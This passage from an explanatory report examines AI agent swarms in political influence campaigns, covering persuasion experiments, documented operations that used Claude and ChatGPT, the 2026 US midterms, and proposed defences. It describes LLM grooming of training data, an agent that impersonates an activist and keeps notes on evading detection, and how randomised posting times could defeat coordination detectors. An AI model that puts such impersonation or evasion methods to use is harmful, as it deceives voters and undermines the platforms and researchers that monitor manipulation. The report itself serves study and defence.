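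These results show that agents can organise a campaign without a human manager, but not that the campaign would persuade people, because the voters were language models too. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) calls the ramifications "alarming" and warns of deeper polarisation, which goes well beyond what a test on 40 simulated users can show. The campaigners were also easy to recognise, because their posts scored about 0.9 for similarity to one another, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents. A swarm is supposed to avoid such uniformity, but nobody had told these agents to vary their style.

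### Experiments on one-to-one persuasion

The largest experiments on people have tested one chatbot talking to one person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with statements on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 2.94 points, or 41%, more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, which implies about 7 points for the message and 10 for the conversation. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

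The most effective instruction to the models was to give people a lot of information. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Tailoring the argument to the person added only 0.43 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results weaken the part of the warning about swarms that assumes messages fitted to each community will be especially powerful. A persona may still have to sound like a local before anyone listens to it.

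Lin and colleagues published related experiments in *Nature* in December 2025. In the American one, 2,306 people exchanged messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect lasted a month. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. But the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, and they had agreed to take part, whereas people on a real platform can scroll past.

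Not every experiment finds an effect of this kind. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people who debated a chatbot changed their opinions only 0.12 points more on a five-point scale than people who read fixed statements, a difference that could easily be chance. The chatbots' positions moved 1.2 points towards those of the people. Even so, it is fairly well established that a single agent can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than elite debaters, including four world champions.

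| Experiment | Who tried to influence | Whom they influenced | Swarm or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centola and colleagues | Confederates pushing one name | People | Component: a committed minority |
| Ashery and colleagues | AI agents pushing one letter | AI agents | Component: a committed minority |
| Chen and colleagues | AI agents without a campaign | People | Component: many agents in one group |
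| Orlando and colleagues | Ten AI agents with a campaign | AI agents | Small swarm, simulated public |
| Hackenburg and colleagues; Lin and colleagues | One chatbot at a time | People | Component: persuasive conversation |

### The case for doubt

The best evidence against alarm comes from a study of an earlier campaign, in which Russia's Internet Research Agency ran Twitter accounts that posed as Americans before the 2016 US election. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, surveyed 1,496 American users repeatedly and matched their answers to the posts in their feeds. They estimate that at least 32 million American users could have seen the campaign's posts. But 1% of the respondents accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% for 98%. Strong Republicans, who mostly didn't need persuading to vote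 for Trump, saw about nine times as many of the posts as Democrats or independents.

The Russian accounts' posts were also far outnumbered. In the last month before the election, respondents had an average of 4 a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure to the Russian accounts and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting, including whether people voted. One weakness is that 1% of the sample is only about 15 people, so the study provides little evidence about the few who saw the most posts from these accounts.

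Simon, Altay and Mercier argue more broadly that demand and attention limit misinformation, not supply. On this view, people already have access to far more false claims than they will ever read, so a machine that produces more of them changes little. The Russian figures fit this view well. AI could easily turn 4 posts a day into 40, but most of the extra posts might still reach the same people.

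Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation was limited by its human workforce, which was expensive, slow to post and slow to learn from its mistakes. They add that it aimed to spread distrust as well as win votes. They argue that a swarm would work through its long presence in a community and through social proof, the tendency to take other people's behaviour as a guide. It could have an effect even if people saw few of its posts, as long as they came to think that their own group agreed.

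Experiments on people support parts of this reply. Asch's subjects and the San Marcos households responded to what others did, and Chen and colleagues found that people adopt a norm that AI agents have created. *More Isn't Always Better* cites studies in which several AI personas that shared a participant's identity encouraged donations or shifted biases on social issues. But *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) describes conflicting results from versions of Asch's experiment with robots. One found no significant conformity, another did, and in a third, children conformed while adults tended to resist. Those subjects could see that they were dealing with robots, so personas that pass for neighbours might have more influence.

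The claim about persistence has less support. The effects that Hackenburg and Lin measured after a month came from brief conversations, and nobody knows whether six months of casual contact would strengthen them or whether people would start to ignore it. In the experiment in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), people followed an accurate bot and also chose to follow other people whose views were close to the bot's, so a persona may be able to change whom its readers listen to. However, that bot was designed to promote accurate beliefs and was not part of a swarm.

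None of these experiments put people among coordinated AI personas that posed as humans for weeks and then measured their political opinions. The Russian case also counts against the reply, because by election day 75 to 80% of the exposures came through reposts by ordinary accounts that respondents had chosen to follow. The messages therefore already carried some social endorsement and still had no detectable effect. The sceptics have the better evidence for national elections. Their case is weaker for a group of 200 people discussing a local matter, where a few dozen personas could supply most of the conversation and no news channel is competing for attention.

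A swarm might also influence a country through the people who interpret public opinion. In their study of African countries, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Those users include many journalists, officials and religious leaders. If they mistake a fabricated majority for national opinion, the false impression can spread by radio and word of mouth to people who never saw the original posts and so can't notice that the accounts were odd.

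### Harms that don't require persuasion

A swarm could do damage without changing anyone's opinion, most clearly through harassment. Thousands of personas could send a journalist, politician or whistleblower abuse tailored to that person and adjusted to the replies. The abuse would look like spontaneous public anger to both the target and bystanders. The target might leave public life before a platform worked out what was happening. The limits on attention that protect the general public offer the target little protection, because the messages arrive directly and are hard to avoid.

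A swarm could also try to influence AI models through "LLM grooming", which means flooding the web with text in the hope that developers will collect it as training data and that their models will later repeat its claims. Schroeder and colleagues point to the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of sites that are awkward to use and have few human visitors. The sites are probably meant for the software that gathers text for AI models.

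There is some evidence that the method can work. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research by Waight and others, who found Chinese state-coordinated media in training data. When Waight's team trained open-weight models on more of it, the models became more favourable to China's institutions and leaders. However, that material came from state media, and copying articles across sites is an older, simpler technique that doesn't require a swarm. Agents could still make the text more varied and so harder to filter out.

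The last harm is general distrust. If people believe that machines write much of what they read online, they may stop trusting strangers, retreat to private groups or say nothing. They may also dismiss real opponents as bots. Platforms and readers might then rely more on follower counts and verification badges, which favour people who are already famous. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could be healthy, for example if more people turned to accountable news organisations. But exposing a campaign can add to this distrust, so some operators may welcome being caught.

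## Influence campaigns found so far and defences against swarms

None of the influence campaigns documented so far is clearly an autonomous swarm. This fits what Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect, which is that mixed operations will come first. In nearly all the known cases, people chose the message and used a language model to help produce it, so these campaigns belong on the two lower levels of the scale, AI-assisted writing and personas that people direct.

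### Early cases

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted generative AI. The site published more articles afterwards, and a survey experiment detected no loss in the articles' credibility, according to the summary by Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues. The experiment didn't measure how many people would have found the articles on their own.

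The network in Rwanda was cruder. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024) describes accounts on X that promoted President Paul Kagame and his party. The network produced over 650,000 messages and used ChatGPT as one of its tools, according to Polity's *AI propaganda campaign in Rwanda has been pushing pro-Kagame messages* (2024). OpenAI's *Rwandan election content* (2024) describes users who generated batches of short comments, typically with hashtags, which then appeared on X under various accounts. The broadcaster VOA reports that the use of AI was discovered when stray ChatGPT text appeared on X.

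Kagame had won over 98% of the vote in 2017 and faced no serious opponent in 2024, so the network can hardly have been meant to win the election. The researchers expected the posts to serve as evidence that he was popular and the election legitimate, which is a simple form of synthetic consensus. After the network was exposed, Forbidden Stories' *The Kagame regime has maintained its disinformation habit* found one of its accounts still posting AI-generated pictures. Other accounts had posted one of the pictures at least five times in four days, a kind of repetition that a capable swarm would avoid.

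Documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company, suggest that some firms want to go further. The documents, which researchers at Vanderbilt University drew attention to in 2025, describe a system that gathers social-media data, profiles people and uses realistic personas to send them tailored messages. GoLaxy disputed this account. If the system worked as described, it would come close to the third level, where agents adapt the campaign themselves, but a company's internal documents are weak evidence of what its product can do.

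### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (September 2026) has the most detailed evidence, describing nine influence operations that used Claude. Anthropic rates their reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The levels in the table are inferred from Anthropic's descriptions, since it doesn't use the four-level scale.

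| Operation, as Anthropic attributes it | What the AI did | Level | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio content, Central African Republic | Wrote scripts, posts and staff contracts | 1 | Four |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Wrote or rewrote articles in about 20 languages | 2 | Two |
| Turkish firm's election platform for Malaysia | Helped to build and run about 1,000 fake accounts | 2 | Two |
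| Staff and contractors of Russian state media | Turned source material into articles and broadcast copy | 1 | — |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Drafted campaign plans, personas and posts | 1 to 2 | Three |
| One operator in Bangladesh | Produced fake news in fixed batches | 1 | Three |
| Iranian opposition group in exile | Impersonated an activist and wrote posts | 2, with features of 3 | Two |
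| One operator in Kenya | Wrote posts in batches of 50 | 1 | One |
| Operation directed by the United Arab Emirates | Wrote briefings, UN testimony and profiles of targets | 2 | Three |

The Bangladeshi operation needed the least human attention. One program prompted Claude for 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and another queued the finished videos on YouTube well in advance, so the campaign could run for weeks without supervision. But it followed a fixed routine and didn't adapt to its audience, so it was closer to a botnet than a swarm.

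The Iranian opposition group came closest to the third level. Its members shared an AI agent with long-term memory files that held approved sources, banned words and ways to avoid detection. The agent could keep producing content without a person directing each session. The group also had it read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know AI was involved. But people updated the memory files, and a committee approved content. Anthropic's account doesn't show the agent changing the campaign's strategy by itself.

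Most of the content in the nine cases drew little or no genuine engagement. The French agency's sites published at least 8,913 articles. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 items a week at its 2016 peak, with a staff of 400. The French agency therefore used a single Claude account to produce about as many items as the Russian one did in nine weeks, although many of the Russian items were short comments or memes, and hardly anyone seems to have read the French agency's articles. The operations with the widest genuine reach used radio and television stations that already had an audience.

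These ratings are limited because Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, and it can't see what happens to content after it leaves Claude. Still, other developers report a similar pattern. OpenAI described an elaborate Russia-linked campaign that appeared to reach relatively small audiences. The campaign was built around a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. In The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*, OpenAI's researchers compare another network's use of ChatGPT to a "content farm" for accounts on Telegram and X.

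### The 2026 US midterms

Before the US midterm elections on 3 November 2026, officials worried that foreign governments would use AI to plan influence campaigns as well as write their content. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported that Russia was the most aggressive of the three countries online, but that it was unclear whether any of them was using AI-planned campaigns against the midterms.

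The Talarico video was a much simpler operation than a swarm. It appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, and falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that more than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. The network-analysis company Graphika and others linked the video, which was probably AI-generated, to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for using fake whistleblowers.

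Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot also repeated the accusation when the monitoring company NewsGuard asked about it. The developers could not have retrained their models that quickly, so the chatbots probably found the claim through web searches at a time when few reliable reports existed. LLM grooming would aim to make this effect last. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 intended the chatbots to pick up the story, and neither the number of views nor the chatbots' answers show whether anyone changed their vote.

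The direct audience for such answers may also have been fairly small. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the election. AI summaries in ordinary search results reach more people, including some who never chose to consult a chatbot. Bode and Groome summarise a conference where researchers were concerned largely with the accuracy of chatbots and with election offices that lack the staff and contacts to deal with AI. Answers to practical questions about voting were generally accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, but accuracy was lower in Spanish.

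Much of the AI content in the campaign was political advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). Some were misleading, and many didn't disclose the use of AI. These figures are not evidence of swarms, because advertisements don't simulate hundreds of independent citizens.

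A case from August came closer to coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Nitzberg (2026) reported in *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* that X said it had found some 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Only 200 of them, or 0.1%, were posting in ways that could manipulate the debate about American AI and energy policy, and this smaller number is the better guide to the network's part in that debate. The figures don't show how autonomously the accounts operated.

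### More content and changed opinions

DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, separates AI's effect on the production of propaganda from the propaganda's effect on its audience. AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but it is still unclear whether the campaigns change public opinion. Nearly all the evidence above concerns production. Counts of articles, accounts and messages are easy to collect, but they don't measure how much a campaign influences its audience.

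Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren of Clemson University measured a third outcome, whether propaganda changes what people talk about. Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026) describes how Linvill and Warren followed 11 invented stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, that Storm-1516 spread through influencers on X. Each story contained a distinctive word, so the researchers could count how many posts about Zelenskyy used that word before and after the story appeared. For instance, hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy together with "Cartier" until Storm-1516 claimed that his wife had spent a million dollars on the brand's jewellery.

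In the week after its release, an invented story accounted for an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy. This count can include posts that repeat a story to debunk it, and people can discuss a claim without believing it. The result therefore doesn't contradict Eady and colleagues, who found no meaningful effect on attitudes or votes. But Linvill points out that politicians may take the conversation as a sign of what the public thinks. If so, a campaign could affect policy without persuading voters. Storm-1516 used influencers and didn't need a swarm to reach this share of posts, although a swarm might make doing so cheaper.

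### Would anyone notice a good swarm?

The absence of documented swarms is weak evidence that none exist if investigators couldn't detect one. The swarm article in *Science* cites a 2021 paper by Diogo Pacheco and others for the usual method of finding coordinated accounts. An investigator chooses a trace, such as the accounts' posting times, images or hashtags, then measures how much each pair of accounts has in common. The investigator links the pairs that overlap far more than chance would explain, and then looks more closely at the groups of linked accounts.

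Posting times are a simple example. A week has about 10,000 minutes. Suppose two unconnected accounts each have a 1% chance of posting in any given minute, or about 100 posts a week. The chance that both post in a given minute is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, so this should happen about once a week. The chance of it happening ten or more times in a week is about 1 in 9 million, so that many matches looks like strong evidence that someone is coordinating the accounts.

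However, a platform has to compare many accounts. Ten thousand accounts form about 50 million pairs, so five or six innocent pairs would reach ten coincidences by chance. Requiring 12 coincidences would cut the expected number of false alarms to about 0.04, but would also miss weaker coordination.

Real people also do not post independently of one another, which is a harder problem. If all 10,000 accounts posted only during the same eight hours of the day, still about 100 times a week each, an average pair would coincide about three times. More than 50,000 uncoordinated pairs would then coincide at least ten times. A football match or a breaking news story would have a similar effect. A detector that does not allow for this shared timing will wrongly flag people who merely live in the same time zone.

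A swarm could easily defeat this test if its software chose each persona's posting times at random. Its accounts' posts would then coincide about as often as those of unrelated accounts. Schroeder and colleagues expect agents to vary their slang, pictures and rhythm in the same way.

Some traces of a campaign are harder to vary than its writing. The French agency's 70 sites looked independent, but the agency had registered their domains within ten weeks and hosted them together. More than 250 commenting accounts were created in the same period. On 11 September 2025, the sites also revealed their connection by publishing almost identical articles within three minutes of one another. A better swarm would have avoided publishing such similar articles together, but it would still need accounts, servers and someone to pay for them.

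An AI developer can sometimes catch a campaign earlier than a platform because it sees the instructions as well as the posts. It can't see the instructions people give to open-weight models. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite experiments in which small open-weight models wrote short political messages for different personas on ordinary hardware, though nobody has yet tested these models in a real coordinated campaign.

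The known cases are therefore a biased sample. They come from operators who used a monitored service, left chatbot text in their posts or attracted researchers' attention. *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) describes the reports of technology firms and independent monitors as "a glimpse" of changing tactics. Fewer people may also be looking for these campaigns. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that cooperation between the US federal government and its state and industry partners had weakened before the midterms.

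The lack of clear cases is evidence against autonomous swarms already being common, but hardly any evidence against a few existing. How strong this evidence is depends on the chance of detection. Suppose each swarm independently had a 10% chance of being discovered, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that nobody had found any would be 59% with five swarms (0.9^5) and about 0.5% with 50.

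### Detection, audits and labels

Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they don't expect any defence to stop every swarm. They first propose that platforms monitor live traffic for unusual coordination and let outsiders audit the results. Such a system would check whether accounts are independent, so nobody would have to decide which political claims are true. Researchers could test it against simulated swarms, although a simulation would include only tactics its designers thought of.

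Coordinated activity may not be enough to identify a swarm, because real movements also coordinate, often in sudden bursts, and a swarm could learn to imitate them. Platforms also have little incentive to look for swarms, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Making detection compulsory would help, but a government could then use the rules to punish platforms it dislikes. Governments can also retaliate against platforms that suspend accounts. When Facebook suspended accounts linked to Uganda's government during the 2021 election, the authorities blocked access to Facebook.

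Parts of this proposal already exist. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks from manipulation of their services, including through fake accounts, and to pay for an independent audit every year. It also gives approved researchers the right to request data. It does not require platforms to run a live swarm detector. The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026) reports that X removed the accounts in July 2026, but the campaign targeted automated replies and fake engagement. Removals are hard to judge without knowing how many such accounts remained and how many real users lost theirs.

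A second proposal, apparently not yet implemented, would give users an optional "AI shield" that labels posts likely to come from a swarm and lets people hide them. Even a good detector would make many mistakes because most accounts are genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to a swarm, and the detector catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the others. It would label 288 accounts, and 198 of those would belong to real people. Swarms could cause more errors by reporting their opponents as fake. A label that shows a probability and the reasons for it would do less harm than an automatic ban, but a user who sees "probably a bot" may not read any further.

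### Proof that an account is human

Platforms could ask for evidence that each account belongs to a different person. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger provenance among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation expensive. Cryptographic methods can let someone prove that they are a real person without telling the platform who they are.

But many people have no official identity documents, and biometric checks create their own privacy risks. Anonymity can also protect people from their government. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues cite research from Egypt, where opponents of the regime used accounts without personal information and deleted posts that called for protests. They want verified people to be able to use pseudonyms, with strong legal protection against unmasking.

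Proof of humanity would also do little against a mixed campaign, in which real people post AI-written messages from their own accounts. An operator could buy or hijack verified accounts, so Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the check from time to time. They also mention a symbolic subscription fee. At $1 a month, a thousand personas would cost $12,000 a year, which might deter the Kenyan operator but not a government. The EU has created a legal basis for digital identity wallets that allow pseudonyms, but it doesn't require people to prove they are human before they post.

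### Defensive agents and an observatory

Defenders could also use their own AI agents to warn communities about a campaign and supply accurate information. Schroeder and colleagues would require clear labels, independent oversight and verified evidence of manipulation before such agents step in. They doubt good swarms could simply outcompete bad ones, because outrage spreads more easily than careful argument and honest agents can't impersonate people.

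Schroeder and colleagues call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, since a government could use the same agents against its critics. Biddle (2025) reports in *Pentagon Document* that the United States wanted AI for overseas propaganda campaigns that would "suppress dissenting arguments". In the Malaysian case in Anthropic's report, the platform managed about a thousand fake accounts while its makers presented it as a defence against disinformation and sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. Schroeder and colleagues' strict conditions are reasonable, but a government inclined to abuse such agents is also the least likely to accept independent oversight.

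An "AI Influence Observatory" carries less risk because it would publish evidence and leave penalties to regulators. Schroeder and colleagues imagine a network of universities, civil-society groups and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence and share incident reports. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues suggest that the African Union and regional organisations could add similar monitoring to their existing work on elections and peace talks. The observatory would need data from platforms and cooperation from governments, which it would sometimes have to investigate.

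Some of this cooperation already happens informally. Clemson's researchers gave OpenAI its first lead on the Rwandan accounts, a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation, and the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner helped expose the one in the Central African Republic. A permanent observatory could make such exchanges routine and publish cases in a form that others can check. That seems worth doing even if swarms remain rare, because it would also help against ordinary campaigns.

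### Cutting the revenue

The last proposal targets the market for manipulation. Platforms could refuse to pay for views of swarm content, ignore fake engagement when they rank posts, and publish audited figures for bot traffic. This might work against services like the Malaysian platform, whose dashboard let the operator set how many artificial views a target should receive. One request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. If X didn't count those views, the client would have little reason to buy them.

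This would hurt commercial operators more than governments. A state that wants to influence an election doesn't need advertising revenue, and Russian state media already have their own audiences. Platforms would also have to identify the fake engagement first, so this measure depends on the same imperfect detectors as the others. Mistakes would be easier to correct, though, because a platform can restore a real user's ranking or payments and wouldn't have silenced them in the meantime. The EU's code of conduct on disinformation includes commitments to keep advertising money away from disinformation, but joining is voluntary, and X left the code's predecessor in 2023.
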